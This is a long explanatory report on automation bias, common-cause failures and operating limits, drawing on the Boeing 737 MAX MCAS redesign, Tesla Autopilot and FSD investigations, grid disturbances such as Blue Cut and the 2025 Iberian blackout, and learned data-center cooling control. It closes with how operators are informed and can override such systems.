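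Control-room operators have advantages that Tesla drivers lack, so there is good reason to expect some difference between them. Operators often have minutes to respond, and Bainbridge considered manual shutdown workable if the process could safely be left for several minutes while the operator worked out what was happening. They also have written procedures, a supervisor, and a next shift that looks at the situation afresh.

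Each of these advantages has limits. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that teams can show automation bias just as individuals can, perhaps because each member assumes that someone else has checked. Procedures cannot cover every event, and Bainbridge found it ironic that plants trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to use their own judgment where the instructions fell short. A new shift may adopt the previous shift's mistaken view of the plant. Operators also nearly always do several tasks at once, and Parasuraman's volunteers missed the most failures under that condition.

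### Users, design and organizations

Kahn and colleagues divide the influences on automation bias into three levels. The user level includes a person's knowledge of the system and confidence in it, the design level includes the interface and the feedback it gives, and the organizational level includes training, staffing and rules about when to use the automation.

The CSET study uses Tesla to illustrate the user level and recommends qualification standards, so that people understand what a system can and cannot do. Better understanding would help, but NHTSA put at least as much weight on design in its findings. The study also says that the driver in the first fatal US Autopilot crash had been watching a movie, but the NTSB found no evidence that he was using a phone or computer. Placing the case mainly at the user level overstates how much the driver's conduct explains the crash.

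The organizational level is more useful to utilities, and the study's example, military air defense, resembles a control room more than a car does. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis are air-defense systems with similar automatic functions. Both can identify an aircraft and either recommend an attack or carry one out unless a person stops it. The Army made automatic operation the default and trained crews largely through rote drills. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units misidentified two allied aircraft and shot them down, killing three people. In some of that year's friendly-fire incidents, the system was set to require human approval, and an operator approved the wrong target.

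Requiring a person to approve each action is a weak safeguard if training and time pressure push that person to agree. Utilities that use AI only for advice should not assume that this makes wrong advice harmless.

The US Navy gave its crews more of the decisions and taught them to doubt the equipment. In 1988, while fighting Iranian boats, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly shown a climbing civilian aircraft, but the crew reported a descending military one. Distrusting automation when it is right can be as dangerous as trusting it too much.

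### The cost of taking automation away

The main objection to reducing automation is that the machine is often better than the person who would replace it, and the Vincennes case supports this. Kahn and colleagues say that automation has made flying safer overall, even though it may erode pilots' skills. They cite Air France 447, which crashed in the Atlantic in 2009. Ice led to inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot shut off, and the crew stalled the aircraft. Stalls are uncommon partly because automation usually prevents them, so crews have little experience of them. Removing the automation would give pilots more practice, but it would probably also cause more stalls.

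It is harder to judge whether drivers would have done better without Autopilot. Neither Tesla's published crash rates nor NHTSA's 467 cases are enough to tell. The agency found that Tesla mostly receives data on crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only about 18% of crashes reported to police.

Some power grid functions have to be automated because no person could act as fast as a protective relay. Bainbridge similarly argued that failures developing within seconds need a reliable automatic response, and that a plant should not be built if nobody can provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

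For slower processes, an owner can keep the automation and still give operators enough real work to stay capable. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period each shift. At one plant she knew of, managers had to be present at night to stop operators from switching to manual control on their own initiative. *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a follow-up to Bainbridge's argument, criticizes treating variation in human performance as a defect, because training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people who adapt.

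Where manual control of the real system would be too risky or expensive, operators need to practice on a simulator. A simple simulator is enough to teach how a process behaves, but training fast and accurate reactions requires a realistic one. Operators should also practice handling automation failures in the simulator, because deliberately making the real system fail more often would teach them to distrust it. Training costs the most where the automation is most reliable, because those operators get the least practice on the job. A utility that buys a very reliable system to save on staff should expect to spend some of the savings on training.

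## Faulty inputs and safeguards that fail together

Training operators to check the automation helps only if they have accurate readings to check it against. On both MAX flights that crashed, the false reading that triggered MCAS also set off the captain's stick shaker and made the two pilots' speed and altitude displays disagree. Boeing had counted on the pilots to step in if MCAS malfunctioned, but the same fault made them less likely to succeed.

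A single point of failure is a part whose failure alone can make the whole system fail. The usual remedy is redundancy, or having more parts than the job requires, such as two pumps where one would do. Redundancy works well against random faults like a worn bearing, but badly against a common-cause failure, in which one fault or condition defeats several supposedly independent safeguards at once. For example, two electric pumps on the same power supply will both stop if the supply fails. Diversity, or making the backups different from each other, reduces this risk. In this case, the second pump could run on diesel.

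MCAS read only one of the MAX's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time, so the second could not protect against a fault in the first.

### What a third sensor adds

Suppose a sensor gives a wrong reading once in every 1,000 demands (occasions when the system needs it). An engineer installs three of them and has the system follow any two that agree. The system fails only if at least two sensors are wrong. If their failures are independent, any pair fails together once in a million demands. There are three pairs, so the system fails about 3 times in a million demands, more than 300 times less often than a single sensor.

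Now suppose that 5% of each sensor's failures have a cause that affects all three, such as ice or the same calibration mistake. Each sensor fails in 1 in 1,000 demands, so the shared failures alone occur in 50 in a million. The table shows how this changes the benefit of adding sensors.

| Arrangement | Share of failures that affect all sensors | System failures per million demands |
|---|---|---|
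| One sensor | not applicable | 1,000 |
| Two of three must agree | 0% | 3 |
| Two of three must agree | 5% | 53 |
| Three of five must agree | 5% | 50 |
| Two of three must agree | 1% | 13 |

Going from three sensors to five makes almost no difference, while reducing the portion of failures that sensors share from 5% to 1% cuts failures to about a quarter. The 5% is illustrative, and the true figure is hard to measure because shared failures are rare. A supplier that claims a very low failure rate from voting should therefore have to justify the shared portion it assumed.

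Voting rules also affect which kind of failure is more likely. A system with two sensors that acts only when both agree will rarely act by mistake, but it will fail to act about twice as often as a system with one sensor, because a fault in either sensor can block it. Boeing accepted this higher risk of failing to act when it redesigned MCAS to require agreement between two sensors.

### The MCAS redesign

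The new software reads both sensors. If their readings differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, it switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turns on a warning light, according to the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). The airline must repair the fault before the aircraft flies again. The errors in both crashes were far larger than 5.5 degrees, which Boeing chose to allow for normal sensor tolerances and differences in airflow between the two sides of the fuselage.

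Boeing also limited what MCAS can do once activated. After activating once, it now cannot activate again until the angle of attack has fallen well below the threshold, even if the pilots use the trim switches. It also stops moving the stabilizer before the pilots lose the ability to keep the aircraft level with the column alone.

These limits still work if both sensors fail in the same way. If birds broke both vanes at once, the two readings could be wrong but similar, and the comparison would not detect a problem. MCAS would then push the nose down once, and the pilots could counter it by pulling back. The FAA considers such a double failure very unlikely, but it tested a single false activation and found that the aircraft could still fly and land safely.

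Several groups, including the British Airline Pilots' Association and families of the Ethiopian Airlines victims, wanted at least three angle-of-attack values. With only two, the computers can detect a disagreement but cannot identify which value is wrong. The FAA replied that the MAX can fly and land safely without MCAS, so the software does not need to keep working after a sensor fails. That reasoning is sound for MCAS, but it would not apply to equipment that has to keep running, such as a reactor's cooling system.

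The redesign still allows MCAS to run on one sensor in some cases. The FAA explains that if the computers detect an electrical fault in one sensor's circuit, they ignore that sensor and MCAS continues with the other. The Lion Air aircraft's original sensor had a fault of this kind before the engineer in Bali replaced it. If a bird hit the remaining sensor after such a fault, MCAS would have nothing to compare it with. The FAA calls that combination extremely improbable, and MCAS would still be limited to one activation.

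The review found other weaknesses in the trim system. A rare fault in a flight control computer could have moved the stabilizer, and the pilots would have had to react in time. Each computer now checks the other's trim commands and can stop them. Wires that arm the trim motor ran too close to wires that control it, so one short circuit might have affected both. Boeing separated them in 12 areas of the aircraft.

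No MAX has had a similar crash since the aircraft returned to service. This is encouraging, but false stall warnings were already rare on older 737s, so the new software has probably faced few real sensor failures. For now, the FAA's tests with deliberately false readings are stronger evidence that the software works.

### The enhanced angle-of-attack system

A false angle-of-attack reading can still set off the stick shaker when MCAS is switched off. The MAX 10 (737-10) adds an enhanced angle-of-attack system, which is meant to deal with erroneous readings more generally. The FAA describes the system as "synthetic", meaning it calculates an angle of attack from other measurements instead of using a third vane.

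A calculated value adds diversity because a bird strike or a badly calibrated vane would not directly affect it. But it is not completely independent. If the calculation used airspeed, for example, a blocked airspeed probe could make it wrong too.

According to EconoTimes' *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX-10, Triggering Safety Upgrade Deadlines* (2026), the MAX 10's approval in October 2026 set two deadlines for the rest of the fleet. From October 20, 2027, the FAA cannot issue a first airworthiness certificate for any new MAX unless its design includes the enhanced system and a way to silence false warnings. From October 20, 2029, no US-registered MAX may fly without them. Until then, some pilots will still fly aircraft in which a single bad sensor can set off a stall warning they have no approved way to silence.

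### When all the cameras feed one model

Voting protects against a sensor whose reading differs from the others. With learned perception, every sensor can work properly while the software misinterprets what they record. For instance, a camera may capture a clear image of a trailer across the road, but the neural network may not recognize the trailer as an obstacle. Two more cameras would help if the first had a dirty lens. But if all three fed the same network, it would probably make the same mistake with each image. The shared portion of such failures would be close to 100%, so three cameras would miss the trailer about as often as one.

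Radar offers more diversity because it does not depend on recognizing an image. The designer must still decide what the car should do when the radar and the camera disagree. Emergency braking on Tesla's early cars needed both to agree, so a miss by either could prevent braking. A second neural network might also help, but it could have the same weaknesses if both networks learned from similar road scenes.

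A utility could make the same mistake by running three demand forecasts and treating their agreement as confirmation. If all three use the same weather forecast, an unexpected heat wave will make all of them wrong.

### The Blue Cut fire

Automatic equipment on the grid also acts on local measurements, often faster than anyone could check them. On August 16, 2016, the Blue Cut fire caused 15 short circuits, or faults, on major power lines in California's Cajon Pass. Protective relays cleared the faults normally. But after one of them, at 11:45 a.m., solar plants across a wide area cut their output by 1,178 megawatts (MW), about as much as a large nuclear reactor produces. The fault had not disconnected any of these plants, according to NERC's *1,200 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2017).

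Solar panels produce direct current, which inverters convert to alternating current for the grid. About 700 MW was lost because inverters calculated that the grid's frequency had fallen below 57 hertz (Hz), from a normal 60. The frequency never fell below 59.867 Hz. Inverters calculate frequency from the shape of the voltage wave, which the fault had briefly distorted. They were set to shut down within 10 milliseconds, less than the length of one wave cycle, so they disconnected before the distortion had passed.

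Most of the remaining loss, about 450 MW, came from inverters that paused because the voltage really had dropped below 90% of normal. Roughly another 100 MW shut down because of excess current on the solar panels' side, which the manufacturers could not yet explain.

The inverters disconnected together because they had the same settings, a common-cause failure that stemmed partly from how manufacturers had read a NERC standard. A table in the standard listed an "instantaneous trip" at 57 Hz or below, which many manufacturers mistakenly took to mean that a plant must disconnect at that point. NERC then recommended clarifying that a plant may disconnect there to protect its equipment, but does not have to.

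Grid operators keep enough spare generation to replace the largest loss they expect from any single failure. If one short circuit can shut down dozens of solar plants, that loss may be much bigger than the output of the largest plant.

An inverter that disconnects when a measurement looks wrong responds much like the redesigned MCAS. But an aircraft can fly safely without MCAS, while a grid cannot run without enough generation. Shutting down may be safest for each inverter but dangerous for the grid when many do it together.

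After the fire, the manufacturer of the inverters that had misread the frequency agreed to make them wait five seconds before disconnecting for low frequency and two seconds for high frequency. The delay addresses the cause, because the wave distortion lasts only a fraction of a second. The voltage problem was harder to fix. One manufacturer said that about 40% of its installed inverters would need major modification or replacement to keep supplying current when the voltage was low. Some inverters came from companies that had gone out of business.

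Large losses of solar power continued. NERC counted 11 events between August 2016 and May 2017, including four on the day of the fire. Its *900 MW Fault Induced Solar Photovoltaic Resource Interruption Disturbance Report* (2018) covers another, after a fire in October 2017, and NERC investigated two more in April and May 2018. More than 100 large solar plants reduced their output during faults in the spring and summer of 2021, according to pv magazine's *Solar inverter reactions to forest fires analyzed* (2022). The American Public Power Association reports that a utility in Utah unexpectedly lost over 900 MW in April 2023, more than 57% of the solar power its region was producing. WECC's *Inverter Based Resource Disturbances in the Western Interconnection* describes four more events between March and June 2024, which also involved wind farms and batteries.

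These later events show that fixing one setting did not solve the wider problem of inverters responding to the same fault in the same way. The frequency error itself did not necessarily recur, since inverters can disconnect for many other reasons.

### How grid software finds bad readings

Control rooms have software, called a state estimator, that can detect false readings. It could not have prevented the Blue Cut losses, because it typically runs every few minutes and the inverters disconnected within milliseconds.

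The estimator fits meter readings to a model of the network, using more readings than it needs. It then calculates the residual, which is the difference between each reading and the value the fit predicts. If the residuals are too large for ordinary meter error to explain, the software usually removes the reading with the largest residual, adjusted for the meter's accuracy, and runs the calculation again.

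For example, suppose 100 MW enters a substation on one line and leaves on two others, which carry 60 and 40 MW. If the meter on the 60 MW line wrongly shows 90, the readings no longer balance. The software cannot identify the faulty meter from these three readings alone, but it could with another meter at the far end of the line. In parts of a network with no spare meters, the software cannot find the error.

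Errors that are consistent with each other are harder to detect. If the incoming meter also showed 130 MW instead of 100, the flows would balance again and the readings would look correct. An attacker who knows the network well enough could create such errors on purpose. The simplest version of the calculation shows why. If z is the list of readings, x is the estimated state of the grid and H is the network model, the residuals are z − Hx. An attacker who adds Hc to the readings shifts the estimate to x + c, and the residuals stay the same:

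(z + Hc) − H(x + c) = z − Hx.

If the model H is wrong, the software may discard accurate readings as errors because they do not fit it. Operators also need to receive the results. Before the 2003 blackout in North America, an Ohio utility's alarm software had stopped working without its operators' knowledge.

### The Iberian blackout

Automatic disconnections caused the power grid in Spain and Portugal to collapse on April 28, 2025, and this did not require faulty measurements. The problem was high voltage. Voltage depends partly on reactive power, which moves back and forth between equipment and the grid without doing useful work. Equipment that absorbs reactive power lowers the voltage, and many Spanish power plants were absorbing it that day. When a plant disconnected, it stopped absorbing reactive power and the voltage rose further, which caused more plants to disconnect.

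A panel of 49 experts convened by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, published its final report in March 2026. The table gives the main events, based on that *Expert Panel Final Report* and Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| From 12:32:00 | Voltage rises as large renewable plants cut output by about 500 MW and smaller ones by 208 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, removing 355 MW |
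| 12:33:16 | Plants near Badajoz disconnect, removing 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in several provinces disconnect, removing 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal begin to fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France disconnect |

More than 50 million people lost power, in some parts of Spain for as long as 16 hours.

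Some of these disconnections may have followed the rules. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) grid to reach 435 kV at times, but required plants to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. A plant with correct settings could therefore disconnect when the voltage was at or just above the permitted maximum.

But the panel found that many protection settings did not meet the requirements or did not suit the needs of the grid. Some plants disconnected at too low a voltage, and some did so instantly, without allowing time for a brief spike to pass. An earlier Spanish government report also listed "apparently improper" disconnections as a main factor, according to Enlit. T&D World's *The Iberian Outage* reports that the panel could not establish the cause of most of the disconnections in the cascade, so it is unknown how much of the lost generation was due to wrong settings.

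Red Eléctrica (2025), which operates the Spanish grid, said that the events went far beyond the "N-1" criterion, the rule that a grid must survive the loss of any one major component. It had an interest in that conclusion, since it was partly responsible for controlling the voltage. The total loss was larger than the rule requires a grid to survive. But planning for one failure at a time is reasonable only if that failure does not cause the next, and here each disconnection raised the voltage for the plants that remained.

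Several safeguards were also unavailable or ineffective for related reasons. Operators had to manually switch on shunt reactors, which absorb reactive power. They had disconnected some of them minutes earlier, when power swings briefly lowered the voltage, and did not have time to reconnect them. Only about 58% of the reactors' capacity was in use at 12:32. Many renewable plants also shared substations, according to EPRI, so when a substation disconnected, it cut off several plants.

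Automatic load shedding, the last line of defense, worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. It disconnects customers when too little generation causes the frequency to fall. It was not designed for a rapid rise in voltage, and disconnecting customers can make that worse by leaving power lines more lightly loaded. A test of the load-shedding equipment would have found nothing wrong, because the equipment was working but had been designed for a different kind of emergency.

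In *Entsoe presents final report for Iberia power outage*, Meyer-Tien counts 17 recommendations from the panel. The panel wants renewable plants to respond directly to changes in voltage, grid operators to automate their shunt reactors, and Spain to keep its grid at or below 420 kV. These measures address the causes it identified, and its simulations indicate that more capacity to absorb reactive power could have prevented the cascade. But the recommendations are voluntary and too recent for the grid's record to show whether they work. The panel also found that the causes closely resembled those of a 2024 blackout in southeastern Europe, and it had to revise two recommendations from the investigation of that blackout to cover rapid increases in voltage.

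It also recommends that grid operators investigate every unexpected disconnection of a power plant, even when the grid handles it without difficulty. This would be useful well beyond Spain. A wrong setting at one plant may well exist at many others, and it is much safer to discover this when only one has disconnected.

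## Using automation outside the conditions it was built for

The load-shedding equipment in Spain and Portugal worked, but its designers had not planned for that kind of emergency. Every automated system has operating limits, which are the conditions its designers built and tested it for. The NTSB gives road type, lane markings, weather, light and speed as examples for cars. For grid software, the limits might include the range of demand, which lines are in service and the share of power from wind and solar.

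Sometimes nobody specifies the conditions an automated system was built for, so nobody can tell when it is operating outside them. Some makers state the limits in a manual and rely on the user to observe them. A system can also enforce its own limits, by not switching on in unsuitable conditions or by handing control to a simpler system when conditions change. One product can combine these approaches. On the Tesla that crashed at Williston, the software limited Autopilot based on speed and seat belt use, but Tesla restricted the type of road only in the owner's manual.

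### The dispute over where drivers can use Autopilot

In the manual, Tesla repeatedly advised drivers to use Autopilot on highways and limited-access roads, which have ramps instead of intersections. The advice made sense because Autopilot could not reliably detect crossing traffic. But the software let the Williston driver use Autopilot on an undivided state road and then on a highway with intersections and driveways. Tesla could have prevented this because, according to the NTSB, its cars already used GPS, commercial road data and speed signs to identify the type of road.

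In September 2017, the NTSB recommended that Tesla and five other manufacturers add safeguards that limit Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. It also asked NHTSA to develop a way to verify those safeguards. Tesla said it would evaluate the recommendations (Fortune, 2017). By February 2021, the NTSB had rated the responses of Volkswagen, BMW, Nissan, Mercedes-Benz and Volvo as acceptable and Tesla's as unacceptable (NTSB, 2021). Tesla had told the board that such limits do not apply to Level 2 systems "because the driver determines the acceptable operating environment".

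Later that year, the NTSB's new chair, Jennifer Homendy, wrote to Elon Musk that Tesla had not responded to the recommendations in four years, according to PBS's *NTSB chair wants Tesla to limit where Autopilot can operate* (2021). She presumably meant a formal reply, since the board had already quoted Tesla's position.

Tesla's argument has some logic, because a driver who is watching the road, as Level 2 requires, can also judge whether it is suitable for Autopilot. But to judge that well, the driver needs to know what the software cannot detect. On a clear, straight highway, a driver has little reason to suspect that the car might miss a truck crossing in front of it.

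After Williston, Tesla varied the timing of its warnings by road type, but drivers could still use Autopilot wherever the lane markings were good enough. The Delray Beach crash followed in 2019. In another fatal crash in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway in Warrenton, Virginia. NHTSA concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time to avoid it.

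NHTSA had declined to develop the verification method. In a letter to the NTSB, NHTSA (2020) called the goal "complex, resource-intensive, potentially impractical". It argued that operating limits have many dimensions, and that Level 2 systems differ widely and change with software updates. US vehicle standards also have to be objective, because manufacturers certify their own compliance, and a car that works only on mapped roads would be difficult to test on a track. NHTSA preferred to use its power to investigate defects. The NTSB called this approach misguided because it means waiting for problems to occur.

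NHTSA's objections are strong against a single method that covers every condition but much weaker against a check on road type. A map can show the road type, and a manufacturer could add a test track to the map.

*Tesla Autosteer Recall Involves 2 Million Vehicles* reports that, at the time of the December 2023 recall, NHTSA described Autosteer as intended for controlled-access highways, except when it works with Tesla's separate feature for city streets. Tesla's *Update Vehicle Firmware to Prevent Driver Misuse of Autosteer* describes extra checks on drivers who use Autosteer on other roads, so the recall discouraged this use but did not prevent it. When NHTSA began examining whether the recall had worked, its review covered the use of Autosteer in unsuitable environments.

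A strict limit on road type would probably have prevented the Williston and Delray Beach crashes, but it would not have helped at Culver City or Mountain View, where the drivers were on freeways. Both fatal Ford BlueCruise crashes also happened on highways where Ford allowed the system to run.

### FSD in fog, glare and dust

Limits on weather and light are harder to enforce because the car must detect them while driving. Tesla began moving from cameras and radar to cameras alone in mid-2021. It added software to warn the driver when the cameras could not see well enough. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) explains how this software came under investigation for late or missing warnings. The agency opened the case in October 2024 after four crashes and eventually identified nine.

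One of the nine was a fatal crash in November 2023. Tesla filed a report on it in June 2024 and began developing an update to the detection software the next day. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected only three of the nine crashes. Tesla's records also include similar crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. NHTSA believes there may be more, because limitations in Tesla's data labeling made such crashes hard to identify.

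NHTSA (2026) upgraded the case to an engineering analysis in March and added about 800,000 cars to it. The latest official step appears to be NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), sent in July. Tesla had until August 12 to answer, and NHTSA does not appear to have sought a recall or closed the case since then.

NHTSA asked which conditions the software can and cannot recognize, and how much time passes between detection, warning and shutoff. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", and about a 2024 update that changed the poor-visibility alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.

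The request also lists public statements by Tesla, which wrote that FSD "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions", and by Musk, who wrote that it "can operate in all conditions". Taken literally, these statements mean that FSD has no weather or visibility limits, but then Tesla would not have needed software to detect poor visibility.

Fog can blind the cameras that are supposed to detect it. A limit based on a map avoids this problem because fog does not affect the map. Where possible, infrastructure owners should therefore use measurements that the controller does not depend on to check whether it is within its operating limits.

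### Why a good test record may not cover new conditions

Engineers usually test a learned controller on past data they kept out of its training. A good score shows that the controller handles conditions like those in the data, but it is weak evidence of how the controller will handle conditions that were rare or absent.

Suppose a grid operator tests a controller on three years of records, with one decision every five minutes, or 315,360 decisions in total. A single day of severe icing accounts for 288 of them, so a controller that got every decision wrong that day could still score 99.9%. If the three years contained no severe icing, the score would be no evidence of how the controller would handle it, and more data from ordinary days would not help.

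The range of actions in the data matters as well as the range of weather. Past records come from the old controller or the operators, who usually kept the plant within a narrow range. A learned controller may predict that an unusual setting will cost less, but that prediction is a guess because the setting lies outside the data.

A learned model can fail on something only slightly unfamiliar. In March 2023, a driverless Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus. According to IEEE Spectrum, Cruise said its model had estimated where the bus ended from the dimensions of an ordinary bus. The car's lidar, which measures distance with laser light, had detected the bus correctly, but the model discarded the lidar data.

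Software can flag current readings that fall outside the training data. This catches some cases, such as record demand. It is less reliable when each reading is normal but the combination is new, such as high demand on a calm evening with two particular lines out of service. A large grid has too many such combinations for any set of records to include them all.

### A simple controller behind a complex one

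A simpler system can keep a plant safe even if engineers cannot predict everything its complex controller might do. Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a general design for this. The complex controller runs the plant as long as the plant stays in a safe region, and a separate monitor switches to a simple backup controller before the plant can leave that region. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose main flight-control software has a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

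The backup can be less efficient, but engineers must be able to verify it by proof or thorough testing. They need to know the states from which it can bring the plant back within limits. The monitor has to switch to the backup while the plant is still in one of those states, so it must act well before the plant reaches a limit.

Take a server room where the air entering the servers should stay below 27°C, the top of the range recommended by the engineering society ASHRAE. Suppose the room can warm by 0.5°C a minute if the learned controller makes a bad choice, and the backup needs four minutes to detect the problem and restore full cooling. The switch must then happen at or below:

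27 − (0.5 × 4) = 25°C.

If the chillers lose power, however, the room might warm by 2°C a minute. The same calculation then gives a switching temperature of 19°C, which is colder than many server rooms normally run. The monitor would have to switch to the backup before anything had gone wrong, and the backup could not help much without working chillers. The backup therefore has operating limits too, and its verification applies only within them.

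A hard limit on the controller's actions is simpler still. The owner sets a permitted range for each setting, and equipment outside the learned software rejects or trims any command outside that range. This works well when the safety of each setting doesn't depend on the others. If the danger comes from a combination of settings, the limits have to cover the combination, and engineers need a good model of the plant to set them.

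### Machine-learned cooling in data centers

Google's data centers are one of the best-documented cases of learned control over industrial equipment. From 2016, software from its AI laboratory DeepMind recommended cooling settings, and operators decided whether to apply them. By 2018, the software was controlling the cooling directly. DeepMind's *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (2018) describes a cycle that repeats every five minutes:

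1. The software collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The software discards settings that break the safety limits or whose effects it cannot predict with enough confidence, and picks the most efficient of the rest.
4. It sends the chosen settings to the data center, where the local control system checks them again before applying them.

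Operators can end AI control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary fixed rules. Some of the checks depend more on the learned model than others.

| Check | Does it depend on the learned model? |
|---|---|
| Discard settings with uncertain effects | Yes, the model estimates its own uncertainty |
| Compare settings with the operators' list of limits | No, if the limits apply directly to the settings |
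| Check the settings again at the data center | No, the local system has its own limits |
| Return to fixed rules | No, the rules run without the model |

DeepMind reported energy savings of about 12% when direct control began and about 30% after nine months. It kept the software within a narrower range than the equipment allowed, giving up some savings for safety.

In a more recent trial, reported in *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan and colleagues (2025) trained a controller on past operating records so that it did not have to learn by experimenting on live equipment. They then let it run air-cooling units in a large working data center. In 2,000 hours of experiments, it saved 14 to 21% of the cooling system's energy and never broke a safety or operating limit.

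Those results are good evidence that learned control can save energy in normal operation. But 2,000 hours is only about 83 days, so the experiments probably included few rare events. The savings also cannot show whether the safeguards would work when the learned model is badly wrong.

On a day several degrees hotter than any in the training data, the model might wrongly predict that one chiller can be switched off. It might rate the prediction as uncertain and discard it, but it might also give the wrong prediction high confidence. The local system could still reject the command under a rule that keeps every chiller running above a certain outdoor temperature. If that rule were missing and the room began to warm, the monitor could switch to the backup and restart the chiller. Each safeguard gives the owner another chance to catch the error, but they can keep the room cool only if full cooling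 is enough for that day's heat.

Full cooling is sometimes not enough. During the record heat of July 2022, several redundant cooling systems failed together at a Google data center in London, and Google shut down part of the site to protect the machines. Google attributed the outage to the cooling failures and the extreme outdoor temperature. Customers lost service, but the servers could be shut down safely.

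### When a storm takes the grid past its limits

Grid operators have long treated unstudied conditions as dangerous. An earlier NERC standard required them to treat any condition without valid operating limits as an emergency and to return to proven limits within 30 minutes. The rule works only if operators can return to those limits, which may be impossible for days in a severe storm.

In February 2021, the Texas grid operated well outside the conditions that had been studied for it. *The Timeline and Events of the February 2021 Texas Electric Grid Blackouts* (University of Texas at Austin, 2021) estimates that if no customers had been cut off, demand would have been about 9,600 MW, or 14%, above ERCOT's most extreme winter scenario. At the same time, frozen equipment and fuel shortages were shutting down power plants.

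Early on February 15, the grid's frequency stayed below 59.4 Hz for more than four minutes. If it had stayed there for nine minutes, more generators could have disconnected to avoid damage, and the grid might have collapsed. ERCOT's operators stopped the decline by ordering utilities to cut off customers. These cuts eventually peaked at 20,000 MW of demand.

If a learned controller had been choosing which generators to run and how to route the power, keeping it on would have meant relying on predictions based on much milder winters. If it had switched itself off, the operators would have had to take over its work while they were already losing power plants. The crew of Air France 447 had to take over at a similarly bad moment. A grid can't pull over and stop as a self-driving car can, and even a stopped car can cause trouble. IEEE Spectrum describes a traffic jam around 20 Cruise cars that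 had lost contact with their control center.

The Texas grid had a simple automatic backup. Relays would have started disconnecting customers at 59.3 Hz, but the frequency fell only to 59.302 Hz. The relays needed only a frequency measurement, so a bad demand forecast could not affect them. A learned controller on a grid should have this sort of backup. But it has limits, as Spain and Portugal found when the main problem was high voltage.

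Storms usually come with some warning, so a utility could reduce the controller's authority a day ahead, while the grid is still stable and operators have time to get used to running more of it themselves. Good triggers would be a weather forecast outside the range the controller was tested on or too many lines out for maintenance, since neither depends on the controller's own confidence estimate.

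After a sudden equipment failure, freezing every setting might be safe in a cooling plant for a few minutes, but on a grid that has just lost a major line, the old settings could overload the remaining lines. The learned controller's backup therefore has to keep making the most urgent adjustments by fixed rules while operators work out what has happened. Utilities could test this by replaying the Texas and Iberian events in a simulator with the learned controller, its backup and a real crew.

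The data center results do not show that such a handover would work on a grid. For now, learned control is safer for tasks the grid can do without, such as reducing energy losses on power lines. The utility could then switch it off before or during a storm and lose only some efficiency.

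## What operators are told and when they can override

Operators can switch off a learned controller before a storm only if they know it is there, can see what it is doing and have a control that stops it. The captain of Lion Air 610 had working cutout switches within reach, but nobody had told him about the software that those switches would have stopped.

### What MAX pilots did not know

Boeing left MCAS out of the manual and training for MAX pilots. In March 2016 it asked the FAA to accept the omission, arguing that MCAS worked in the background and only in conditions airline pilots would hardly ever meet. The FAA agreed. Boeing was extending MCAS to low speeds at about the same time, but the FAA staff who dealt with pilot training did not know.

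Boeing also had a commercial reason to say little about MCAS. It was selling the MAX on the promise that 737 NG pilots could switch to it after a short computer course, without simulator training, which is expensive and takes pilots away from flying. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, Boeing had agreed to cut the price by $1 million per aircraft for Southwest Airlines if the FAA required simulator training. That would have cost Boeing $150 million on Southwest's first order of 150 aircraft. Notes from a 2013 Boeing meeting record a concern that calling MCAS a new function could mean more certification and training work, and a proposal to describe it to outsiders as an addition to an existing trim system.

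Knowing how MCAS moved the stabilizer would have given the Lion Air crews a better chance, though there was a technical argument for not telling pilots about it. Pilots cannot learn every function of an airliner's software, and the runaway-stabilizer procedure depends on what the stabilizer is doing, whatever the cause. But pilots who think of a runaway as continuous movement may not recognize one that stops when they use the thumb switches and starts again five seconds later.

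Telling pilots about MCAS might not have been enough. The crew that landed safely in Jakarta had never heard of MCAS, while the Ethiopian crew crashed even though the FAA had ordered a revised procedure four months earlier. That order described the symptoms but did not name MCAS. Boeing first named it in a message to airlines three days later. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended removing hazards through design where possible and relying on pilots as little as possible. The FAA has nevertheless required simulator training for MAX pilots since it cleared the aircraft to fly again in 2020.

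The cockpit also had no direct sign that MCAS was active. Boeing had rejected an indicator light. Pilots could see the trim wheel turning, but the wheel also turns during other automatic trimming, so they could not tell from it which function was responsible.

The sensor-disagreement alert was also misleading, because on most aircraft it could not appear even when the sensors disagreed. Boeing had intended it as standard equipment, so pilots had reason to think that no alert meant the sensors agreed. Boeing discovered the error in August 2017, a few months after the first deliveries. It decided that the error did not affect safety, planned to correct it in a 2020 software update, and told the FAA and most airlines only after the Lion Air crash.

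### Autopilot and Full Self-Driving as names

The driver in the Culver City crash had not read his manual, and many other drivers probably haven't read theirs. A product's name may be the first thing drivers learn about it, and some may know little else.

*What's in a name* (Teoh, 2020) describes a telephone survey in which 2,005 US drivers each heard two of five names for Level 2 systems, chosen at random and without the car brand, and answered questions about what would be safe while using them. Of those asked about "Autopilot", 48% thought taking their hands off the wheel would be safe, compared with 33% or fewer for each of the other names (IIHS, *New studies highlight driver confusion about automated systems*, 2019). Six percent thought a nap would be acceptable, compared with 3% for the others. One of the other systems, Cadillac's Super Cruise, monitored the driver's gaze and did not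 require hands on the wheel, so the names were a poor guide to what each system allowed.

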